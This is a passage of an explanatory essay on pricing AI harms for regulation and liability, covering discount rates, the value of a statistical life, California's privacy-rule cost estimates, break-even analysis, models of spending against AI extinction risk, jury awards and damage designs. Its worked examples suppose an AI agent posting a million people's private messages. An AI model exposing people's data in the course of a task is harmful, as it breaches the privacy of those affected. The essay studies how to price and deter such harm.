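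Estimates of AI damage would be less sensitive to the discount rate, at least for harms expected soon. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% divides the present value of a loss a century away by 120, but that of a loss ten years away by only 1.6. The estimates would be just as sensitive to the choice of scope, since people all over the world use the same few models, and an American rule could prevent harm mostly to foreigners.

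### Why the value of a life has been steadier

Agencies also put a dollar value on preventing deaths, and this number has caused far fewer problems. It comes from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Sunstein put it at about $9 million in 2014, and Jones (2025) writes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US agencies routinely use $10 million or more. Inflation alone could explain the increase.

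The value avoids most of the choices that change the carbon figure. The risks are usually near in time, the people at risk are mostly Americans, and analysts don't need to model the next three centuries. Several agencies also use similar values for very different rules, so an official who raised the number to justify one rule would make many others look better too. The gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept also seems to matter less. Sunstein cites research that finds no such gap in estimates from labour markets, whereas the health and safety surveys described earlier produced ratios of 5 to 10.

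An estimate can be stable and still be wrong. Sunstein concedes that a car worker may have little idea how dangerous the job is, in which case the worker's wage is poor evidence of what safety is worth. A single value for everyone also ignores who is harmed and how. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles at a cost of $546 to $620 million, although the quantified benefits were only $265 to $396 million. It did so partly because many of the people hit by backing vehicles are small children, and the driver is sometimes the child's parent.

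The department never calculated how much these considerations had to be worth. If all the quantified benefits rose in proportion to the value of a life, that value would have to be between $12 million and $21 million for the rule to break even. Many people would accept $12 million as the value of a toddler's life, and perhaps $21 million.

An agency can also decline to use a value that it has, evidently even a steady one, if the administration doesn't want it counted. Johnson (2026), in *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, describes a plan to compare the dollar cost of limits on common air pollutants with health benefits described only in words.

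### Two prices for California's rules

California has made one of the most detailed attempts to price a rule about AI. Its privacy agency, the CPPA, wrote regulations that require cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and that let people find out about, and opt out of, automated decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. CPPA's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated the costs for 52,326 businesses. The agency then narrowed the rules, and the estimates changed:

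| | August 2024 draft | Final rules, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost | $3.5 billion | about $1.25 billion |
| First-year cost of automated-decision rules | $835 million | about $142 million |
| Cost over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Quantified benefit over ten years | just under $190 billion | $282 billion |

*Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (Privacy World, 2025) reports reductions of $2.25 billion overall and 83% for automated decisions, and the first-year figures for the final rules follow from these. *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives the ten-year costs.

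Estimated costs fell because the rules now cover less, not because anyone measured them better, yet the stated benefit rose by half. According to CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the definition of automated decisions no longer includes systems with human involvement, and the opt-out no longer covers profiling for advertising or the use of personal data to train such systems.

That is possible because the benefit has nothing to do with automated decisions. It consists entirely of cybercrime that audits and risk assessments might prevent. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, calculated it as

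benefit = reported losses × 5 × 12.6%

The factor of 5 comes from assuming that victims report only 20% of losses, a rate taken from a single ransomware case. The 12.6% comes from an IBM report, in which breaches cost that much more at companies with poor legal compliance. Multiplying forecast losses by both figures gives a benefit of $1.5 billion on losses of $2.4 billion in 2027, and $66 billion on losses of $105.2 billion in 2036.

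The forecast is the weakest part. It projects that reported losses will grow 44-fold in nine years, and with the fivefold adjustment the total would reach $526 billion a year, roughly an eighth of California's economy in 2024. The growth rates look too high because Behnke and colleagues divided the total percentage increase by the number of years, and the forecast then evidently compounds the result. If losses quadruple in seven years, this method gives 43% a year, but compounding 43% for seven years multiplies losses by 12.

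The final rules are estimated to return $59 for every dollar of cost, so the benefit could be greatly overestimated and still exceed the cost. But two changes together would eliminate that margin. CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the benefit in 2028 at $1 billion. If it stayed there for ten years, the total would be $10 billion, still twice the cost. Also removing the fivefold adjustment for unreported crime would reduce the total to $2 billion, and the rules would fail on the quantified benefits alone.

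The same statement compares the rules with two alternatives, but the ranking makes little sense. The looser alternative costs more than the final rules ($7.8 billion against $4.8 billion), and the stricter one has a smaller benefit ($186 billion against $282 billion). The agency probably updated the figures for its own rules but kept the 2024 figures for the alternatives. Its rules may still be the best option, but this comparison is not good evidence for that.

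Nobody estimated the value of what consumers gain, which is more control over their data, more transparency and less discrimination. Behnke and colleagues found no data for valuing the automated-decision rules, so the part of the package most clearly about AI has a cost but no measured benefit.

The costs are disputed too. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* fairly criticizes the official estimate of $6,768 for a risk assessment (120 hours at $56.40), since outside consultants at $148 an hour would charge $17,760 for the same hours. It also puts the ten-year cost of the 2024 automated-decision rules at $18 to $28 billion using official wages, which looks like an error because the official yearly figures add up to only $2 to $3 billion.

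The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act has a similar gap. It estimated that compliance for a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of that amount, with further costs for checking compliance and for human oversight. It discussed the benefits for safety and fundamental rights but did not add them up in euros.

### How large would the benefit have to be?

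Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that an executive order has required US agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major rules since 1993. The White House budget office gives guidance on how to do this in Circular A-4. The Biden administration revised the circular in 2023, with new advice on discounting and on effects that have no dollar value, according to ExecutiveGov. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the Trump administration withdrew the revision in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. This returned agencies to discount rates of 3% and 7%, instead of the revision's 2%.

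Under the 2003 version, an agency that can't price an important benefit should do a break-even analysis to find how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example from Sunstein in which a project has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in costs but would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project should go ahead only if an otter is worth less than $5,000. People who can't put a dollar value on an otter may still be able to say whether it is worth more than $5,000.

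Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, wants agencies to do this with more discipline. He thinks they should look for a lower or upper bound on the benefit, or compare it with something that already has a price, such as a statistical life. If neither is possible, they should state what they don't know and the conditions under which the rule would be justified.

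A break-even calculation could fill part of the gap in California's assessment. A first-year cost of $142 million is about $3.60 for each of the state's 39 million residents. The benefits cover that cost if being able to refuse an automated decision on a loan or a job is worth at least $3.60 to the average Californian. If 1% of residents ever use the right, it has to be worth about $360 to each of them in that year, which is less obvious.

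For a safety rule, the unknown is usually the chance of a disaster, and the break-even point is

smallest worthwhile cut in yearly risk = yearly cost ÷ harm

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take a combined 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or $0.5 million at $100 an hour. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* quotes one executive's guess of up to $815,500 per company, or about $12 million for all 15. The last column below adds a hypothetical rule that requires long safety tests before release and costs $2 billion a year, mostly through delay.

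| Harm from the disaster | Reporting, $0.5 million | Reporting, $12 million | Testing, $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 80 | Never worthwhile |
| $100 billion | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 50 |
| $3.5 trillion | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 1,750 |

(The bottom row uses the loss from Lloyd's hypothetical attack on payment systems.)

Large disagreements about cost, and even larger ones about harm, may not matter for the reporting rule. If reports have even a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of helping officials stop a $100 billion disaster, the rule is worth having under either cost estimate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise argues that rules about process, such as registering a powerful model, often have no substantial downside. However, a report prevents harm only if someone reads it and acts on it, so the calculation should include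 the cost of acting.

The testing rule, by contrast, has to cut the yearly risk of a $100 billion harm by two percentage points, which is impossible if the risk was only 1% to begin with. Cheaper compliance would help. *Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests writing rules that take effect only once AI can do much of the compliance work. If that reduced the cost of the tests to $500 million, the required cut would fall to half a percentage point.

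### The guess in the probability

In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) objects that break-even analysis can make a guess look like a calculation. Agencies use it when they know too little to make an estimate, so there is no good reason to think they can set reliable bounds. He expects them to dismiss unlikely disasters in particular, as officials did before the September 11 attacks and before a tsunami caused nuclear meltdowns. Years without an accident make people confident, and colleagues who disagree may find it safer to keep quiet.

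He also warns against asking only whether the benefit will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and has a 95% chance of preventing $50 million in harm and a 5% chance of preventing $10 billion. There is a 95% chance that the rule will cost more than the harm it prevents, but its expected benefit is about $548 million, $500 million of which comes from the unlikely case.

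Farber also worries about borrowing the price of one injury to value another. An official analysis of prison rape valued preventing one forcible rape of an adult at $310,000 to $480,000. This implies that someone would take a job with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of being raped for about $4,000 more in pay. He sees no particular reason to trust this figure, and an analyst who used it as a benchmark for another injury would bring the same doubt into the new estimate.

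The best reply is that every decision about a risky technology, including doing nothing, involves a guess about probability. With break-even analysis, people at least have to state that guess in a form others can dispute. Someone who opposes the $12 million reporting rule has to argue that it would lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by less than 1 in 8,000.

This works well when the required probability is extreme, because most people will then agree on whether the true probability is higher or lower. It works poorly for the testing rule, where one expert will say the tests cut the risk by 1 in 20 and another will say 1 in 2,000. The analysis then shows clearly where the experts disagree but doesn't help resolve the disagreement. Farber thinks agencies might do better to use formal methods for deciding under uncertainty, or to describe the effects in words and follow any priorities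 Congress has set.

Opponents of AI rules have also used cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an overwhelming case against regulating AI for existential risks at present because regulation would delay AI's benefits. The article responds by citing Sunstein himself, who accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability. Neither position requires a dollar value for the harm, but McGinnis has to assume that the risk is small or that rules would do little to reduce it.

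### Spending against extinction

The value of a statistical life gives a starting point for pricing the risk that AI kills everyone. Jones notes that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of US output per head. How much to spend also depends on how much of the risk money can remove. In his model, people choose how much to spend each year before a single moment of danger, and each additional dollar lowers the risk by less.

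His baseline has a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, without counting future generations at all. He varied one assumption at a time:

| Assumption (baseline) | Lower value | Best spending, % of GDP | Higher value | Best spending, % of GDP |
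|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending (1%) | 0.5% | 8.3 | 2% | 23.2 |
| Share of risk that money can remove (50%) | 20% | 5.9 | 80% | 20.8 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (50%) | 20% | 7.2 | 80% | 12.5 |
| Value of a life ($10 million) | $5 million | 8.3 | $15 million | 20.2 |
| Years until the danger (10) | 5 | 16.9 | 20 | 10.2 |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of a life, because the model multiplies the two. If spending is more effective, the optimal amount can fall, because less is needed. Giving some weight to one future generation raises the baseline to 29.5%.

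The table makes the result look sturdier than it is, because spending doesn't decline gradually towards zero. Jones shows that it is best to spend nothing when the first dollar buys too little safety, roughly when

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1

with the value measured in years of income per person. Solving his equations for other risks gives spending of 8.3% of GDP at a 0.5% risk, about 0.6% at a 0.25% risk, and nothing below about 0.24%. Spending also drops to zero if a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. The value of a life would have to fall to about $2.4 million to have the same effect, far below what US agencies use.

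So the dollar value, which economists have studied for decades, matters less here than the probability of an existential catastrophe and how well spending reduces it. Neither can be observed in a market. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the probability at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Jones's 1% would be cautious by comparison, but the survey answers are opinions about an event without precedent.

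Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third. The simulations show how the assumptions combine, but the results depend on the ranges he chose. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to an eighth.

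Percentages from other models measure different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that even with a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. That is the value of complete safety, whereas Jones asks how much to spend on safety measures that work imperfectly. Growiec and Prettner also find that, in their baseline, society should develop the technology only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

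That threshold depends heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. Explosive growth is worth a considerable risk if each doubling of income adds as much to wellbeing as the last, but not if extra income soon stops mattering. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), accepting the risk was worthwhile in an earlier model by Jones only if each doubling added about as much as the last or if AI would greatly lengthen people's lives.

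The effectiveness of safety work is the assumption researchers have the best chance of measuring. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator who promises both to keep risk below a ceiling and to let developers finish by a deadline. If safety research might be only half as productive as the model's central estimate, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. If the regulator can rule out anything below 69% of that estimate, one policy allows it to keep both, but customers lose 13% of the AI services they would have received over five years. Ruling out anything below the estimate itself reduces the loss to 4.1%. In this model, better evidence about safety research therefore preserves about 9% of five years of AI services, without anyone having to agree on the value of a life.

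## Which ways of setting damages depend least on a contested valuation?

People tend to agree on how bad a harm is but not on how many dollars it is worth. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) tested this in *Assessing Punitive Damages* with 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short cases in which someone had sued a company over an injury and had already won $200,000 in compensation. The 28 versions of the cases varied the size of the company and sometimes the severity of the injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was from 0 to 6, another rated how severely the company should be punished, also from 0 to 6, and a third named a sum in punitive damages.

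The team then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each case and taking the median as the verdict. Repeating this with new juries shows how much a verdict depends on who is on the jury. The correlation between two sets of verdicts was 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment (1 would be perfect agreement), but only 0.42 for dollars. Men and women, rich and poor, and black, white and Hispanic respondents all ranked the cases in nearly the same order.

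| Case, with a large company | Punishment rating | Median award | 95% range of simulated juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drunk security guard shoots a circus visitor | 4.95 | $560,000 | $200,000 to $2.75 million |
| Motorcycle brakes fail after too little testing | 4.82 | $1 million | $225,000 to $4 million |
| Managers hide benzene exposure from workers | 4.79 | $1 million | $290,000 to $4 million |
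| Airbag opens while a woman is driving | 3.27 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |

Jurors' awards are erratic because dollars have no upper limit and jurors have no agreed reference point. Psychologists see the same pattern when they ask people to rate loudness with numbers. One listener may call a sound 200 and another 10. If a louder sound follows, they may say 500 and 25. Their numbers are 20 times apart, but they agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud. Telling everyone at the start that the first sound is a 10 removes most of the disagreement. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), the technical account of the study, likewise treats the erratic awards as a familiar feature of unbounded scales.

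The contrast between 0.89 and 0.42 probably slightly overstates the advantage of ratings. Because the rating scale stops at 6, one extreme juror has less effect on the result. Half of the 28 versions had average punishment ratings above 4 and the rest were below 3.3, so much of the agreement may come from jurors telling serious cases from mild ones. Sunstein and colleagues also accept that awards look fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, but they point out that defendants pay in dollars. Exxon paid for the study while it was appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the Valdez spill.

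The simulated jurors never talked to each other, but discussion seems to make things worse. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a later experiment in which about 3,000 people deliberated in groups of six. In a case about a defective yacht, the median individual wanted to award $450,000 and the median jury awarded $1 million. In 27% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as any member had wanted beforehand. Real juries can be just as erratic. *Punitive Damages*, a book on these experiments, cites two identical lawsuits against BMW in the same Alabama court, before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

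These experiments were about punishment, and compensation could be different. But jurors who compensate pain also have to put a dollar amount on something without a price. In one study that Sunstein and colleagues cite, the severity of the injury explained only 40% of the variation in awards. In another, awards varied much less when jurors first saw typical awards for similar injuries. Showing jurors a cap instead could increase the variation, perhaps because some treated the cap as a suggested award.

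### Bands and fixed sums

British employment tribunals give their judges a reference point of this kind. When an employer has discriminated against someone, the judge compensates the injury to their feelings using three "Vento bands", named after a 2002 case. The tribunals' presidents, Walker and Clarke (2026), in *Employment Tribunal awards for injury to feelings and psychiatric injury*, set these bands for claims from 6 April 2026:

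- £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases
- £12,600 to £37,700 for cases in the middle
- £37,700 to £62,900 for the most serious, with more possible in exceptional cases

The judge chooses a band, and a point within it, based on the employer's conduct and its effect on the employee, as the law firm Gordons explains in *Injury to feelings awards* (2026). The Judicial College's guidelines for personal injury similarly give a range of sums for each kind of injury. In both systems, judges compare the case with others instead of pricing distress from scratch.

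The Vento bands change little from year to year. Forbes Solicitors' *Increase to Vento Bands for Injury to Feelings Awards from April 2026* (2026) shows that the top of the lowest band rose from £12,100 to £12,600, or about 4%, to keep up with prices. Walker and Clarke admit that their price index has shortcomings, but even a bad index would introduce only a small error compared with the 16-fold gap between what people would pay for privacy and what they would accept to give it up. The bands also meet at their edges, so a judge who is unsure whether a case belongs at the top of one band or the bottom of the next will award about £12,600 either way. With a $1 billion liability threshold, a small difference in valuation near the threshold can change whether liability applies.

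This approach has two weaknesses. Judges keep a lot of discretion, since the top of the lowest band is nearly ten times its bottom, and somebody has to examine every claim. If a million people sued over a leak and each judge could hear 1,000 claims a year, hearing them all would take 1,000 judges a full year. A court could instead hear a random sample of 400 claims and pay everyone the average, but then the people with the worst losses would get no more than anyone else. If awards varied so much that their standard deviation equaled their mean, the sample average would typically be off by about 5%.

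When the law sets a fixed sum per violation, a court counts violations instead of valuing the harm. It doesn't need to hear evidence of distress, but the award ignores how severe the harm was. The Illinois fingerprint cases also show how much the total can change when the law doesn't define what counts as a violation. A sum large enough to make one person's lawsuit worthwhile can add up to an excessive total when a million people claim it.

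### Profits and turnover

A court can avoid valuing the victim's loss by making the wrongdoer hand over the profits from the wrong, a remedy American lawyers call disgorgement. On June 4, 2026, in *Sripetch v. SEC*, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, can seek disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. According to AP, Sripetch took part in frauds involving at least 20 penny-stock companies, and some of these frauds involved buying shares, promoting them and selling once the price rose. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) reports that the SEC won orders for $10.8 billion in profits and interest in the 2025 fiscal year, though a large part came from one long-running case.

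Making a company surrender its profits would work well if it had secretly sold its users' chat logs. It would work poorly for accidents, because the only profit from a leak is the money saved on precautions. If a developer skipped $3 million of testing and exposed a million people, it would owe $3 per person. Paying out such small sums might not be practical, and Cadigan and colleagues note that the Court has left open whether the SEC can claim profits that it can't feasibly distribute to investors.

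Another problem is that slightly underestimating the gain can remove the deterrent. In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) give the example of someone who gains $1,000 from a harmful act. If the court puts the gain at $950, the wrongdoer still profits by $50, whether the act did $2,000 or $200,000 of harm. If the court instead bases liability on a $200,000 harm, it can underestimate that harm by a great deal and still deter the act.

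They also calculated the effect for a million people who each decide whether to do something harmful, with gains and harms ranging from $1 to $100. Courts misjudged both by minus one, zero or plus one dollar, with equal probability, and people knew the error in advance. Society lost 32% of the best achievable result when liability depended on gains, because about a third of wrongdoers could expect to keep a dollar. It lost less than 1% when liability depended on harm. Raising the maximum error in measuring harm to $25 made the losses 35% and 4%. Even that error is small for privacy valuation, so the 4% figure understates the loss for leaks, but the result still shows why a stable payment isn't enough.

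Charging double the estimated gain would solve the problem in the example, since $1,900 is more than $1,000. US racketeering law already allows fines of up to twice the gross profits. But if only one wrongdoer in ten is caught, the multiple has to be at least ten, and lawyers can dispute that multiple too.

Fines based on turnover use a figure that accountants have already checked. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently break the EU AI Act's rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Maximum fines for other breaches of the Act range from 1% of turnover or €7.5 million to 7% or €35 million, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

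The percentage sets the maximum only for providers with more than €500 million in turnover. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could in theory owe €15 million, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate. The Commission must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so an estimate of harm can still affect the fine but can't raise it above the maximum.

Turnover is a poor guide to harm. A developer that gives its model away could cause a huge disruption while earning almost nothing, and its maximum fine would be €15 million. The fine also doesn't compensate anyone. The Texan respondents charged larger companies more, but not in proportion to their size. The large companies in their cases had about ten times the profits of the medium-sized ones and paid about twice as much, $1.01 million against $0.53 million on average.

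### Agreeing on the price beforehand

A valuation protocol is a set of rules, fixed before any incident, for turning facts about a harm into a sum of money. It would list kinds of harm, give a sum for each, and define who counts as a victim and when the harm ends.

Sunstein and colleagues' results suggest one way to set damages. They used everyone's answers to fit a curve between punishment ratings and dollars, then had simulated juries give only a rating, which the curve converted into an award. For the typical case, these awards were less than half as far from the median of the whole sample as awards the juries named in dollars. They were closer in 25 of the 28 cases, although the team fitted and tested the curve on the same cases. The team also mentions a similar approach for environmental damage, in which people compare a new loss with a few standard scenarios that already have prices.

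For leaks, a large sample of people could rate how bad it is for one person to have various kinds of data exposed. Suppose they give ordinary messages a 2 and therapy notes a 6, and the legislature sets the payments for these at $100 and $900. A simple curve through both points is

payment = $25 × rating²

so a medical record with a rating of 4 would be worth $400. If another sample rated it 3.5 or 4.5, the payment would be $306 or $506. The people giving ratings should consider a single victim, because the bird survey suggests that their answers wouldn't rise properly with the number of victims. Counting the victims is a job for investigators.

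Someone still has to choose the $100 and the $900, and doubling both doubles every payment. That choice is just as arbitrary under the protocol, but people argue about it once, in public, instead of in every lawsuit. Developers would lobby for low figures, since they already know they will pay. The protocol also fails for harms nobody thought to list, so it needs a rule for those, such as using the closest listed harm until the next revision.

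To compare the designs, suppose an AI developer with $2 billion in turnover saved $3 million by skipping tests. Its agent then posted one million people's private messages, including therapy notes from 10,000 of them.

| Design | Does the payment change with the valuation method? | Does it follow the size of the harm? | With one million victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vento-style bands | Only if judges revise the bands | Yes, person by person | At least £1.3 billion, after a million hearings |
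| Fixed sum of $1,000 | No | With the number of victims, not the severity | $1 billion |
| Surrender of profits | No | No | $3 million, or $3 each |
| Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Not above the maximum | Only up to the maximum | Up to $60 million, none of it for victims |
| Protocol | Only when revised | By number of victims and kind of data | $108 million |

Damages based on surrendered profits depend least on what the harm is worth, but they also track the harm least closely. The protocol seems the best choice for large leaks, with bands for the few victims whose losses are serious and unusual. Restoration cost worked fairly well for marshes, but it can't be used here because nobody can restore secrecy. Insurance with a fixed payout still requires someone to choose the payout.

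The totals in the last column differ by a factor of more than 300, so choosing a design means deciding how much a leak should cost. A legislature that adopted the $1,000 sum for its simplicity would in effect be valuing ordinary messages at ten times the protocol's figure.

### Steady and wrong, or erratic and right?

The main objection to these designs is that they keep awards stable by paying victims the wrong amount. A flat sum for everyone in a leak, like a fixed insurance payout, gives some victims too much and others too little. The objection is right as far as compensation goes. Illinois partly addresses it by letting victims prove a larger loss, but those victims then face the same disputes over valuation.

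A predictable, approximate award can deter better than erratic awards that are right on average. Suppose a leak does $100 million of harm, and courts award $10 million half the time and $190 million the other half. A developer with only $50 million would pay either $10 million or $50 million, for an expected payment of $30 million. A fixed award of $40 million is always below the actual harm, but it gives this developer more reason to be careful.

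The reply is much weaker for a developer that can pay $190 million. Its expected payment is $100 million under the erratic awards, which equals the harm, and $40 million under the fixed sum. Sunstein and colleagues agree that unpredictable awards need not distort a company's decisions if it can work out the average. They add that companies will waste money predicting awards, and that cautious managers may give up useful activities for fear of an extreme award. Even so, a fixed sum that is 60% too low will cause the large developer to take too little care every year until someone corrects the sum.

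The value of accurate damages also depends on what the developer knew beforehand. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that an exact figure can't influence an injurer's precautions if the injurer didn't know, when choosing them, how much harm it might do. *Information and the aim of adjudication* distinguishes injurers who can foresee only the average harm, those who can foresee the exact harm, and those who could find it out at a cost.

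Suppose two companies each hold data on a million people. One holds shopping lists, and a leak would do $5 of harm per person. The other holds therapy notes, and a leak would do $500. A safeguard would lower the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. At the therapy company, it would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but if damages are a flat $100 per person, it would save the company only $1 million. The company won't buy the safeguard if it costs $3 million a year. The shopping company would pay up to $1 million a year for a safeguard that prevents only $50,000 of harm. The critics of flat sums are right in this case, because both companies know what data they hold. A protocol with separate payments for the two kinds of data would solve most of the problem.

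If the developer of a general-purpose agent can't tell whose files the agent might copy, it can plan only for the average leak. A flat payment equal to the average harm then gives the developer the same incentive as an exact award in each case. If an audit could show what the agent has access to, payments that vary with the harm would give the developer a reason to pay for one, but a flat payment would not. Payments should therefore vary mostly with facts a company could know before the incident, such as the kind of data, how many people it covers and whether it is encrypted. Measuring how badly a particular victim slept afterwards helps to compensate that victim but adds little to deterrence.

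### How to report an estimate

Until such rules exist, courts and agencies will have to use estimates, and many of the misleading totals in earlier sections would have done less harm with a few more lines of description. Here is what those lines could look like for the licensing-office leak, using the German court's €100 as the main figure:

| Item | Entry | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $10.6 million for loss of control over private messages | |
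| Price year | 2024, at $1.06 to the euro | Small over a year or two |
| Baseline | None of the messages were public before | $6.4 million if an earlier leak had exposed 40% of the victims |
| Population | All 100,000 people whose messages the agent posted | $0.3 million if only the 3,000 whose messages somebody opened count |
| Mean or median | Neither, since the court suggested a flat sum | The survey figures in the range below are medians, so their totals are probably too low |
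| Range under rival methods | $0.5 million to $96 million | |
| Most important assumption | Whether people already own their privacy or have to buy it | A factor of 16 |

(The 40% and the 3,000 are invented. The range runs from one month at the $5 that people would pay to a year at the $80 a month they would accept.)

The price year matters more for older figures. Comparing the 1997 and 2014 ecosystem estimates without adjusting for inflation overstates the growth. The baseline should describe what would have happened without the incident, and account for sales that a business recovered later or computers that would have crashed anyway.

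The analyst should take the most care with the range, rerunning the estimate with methods that a competent opponent would choose and stating which method produced each end. One survey's margin of error can't replace this range, because it covers only the variation from asking different people the same question. The analyst should also change one assumption at a time and report which one moves the total most. In the licensing-office example, that assumption is whether people already own their privacy or have to buy it. Once a judge has ruled on this, the range narrows to $0.5 million to $6 million if they have to buy it, or $8 million to $96 million if they already own it.
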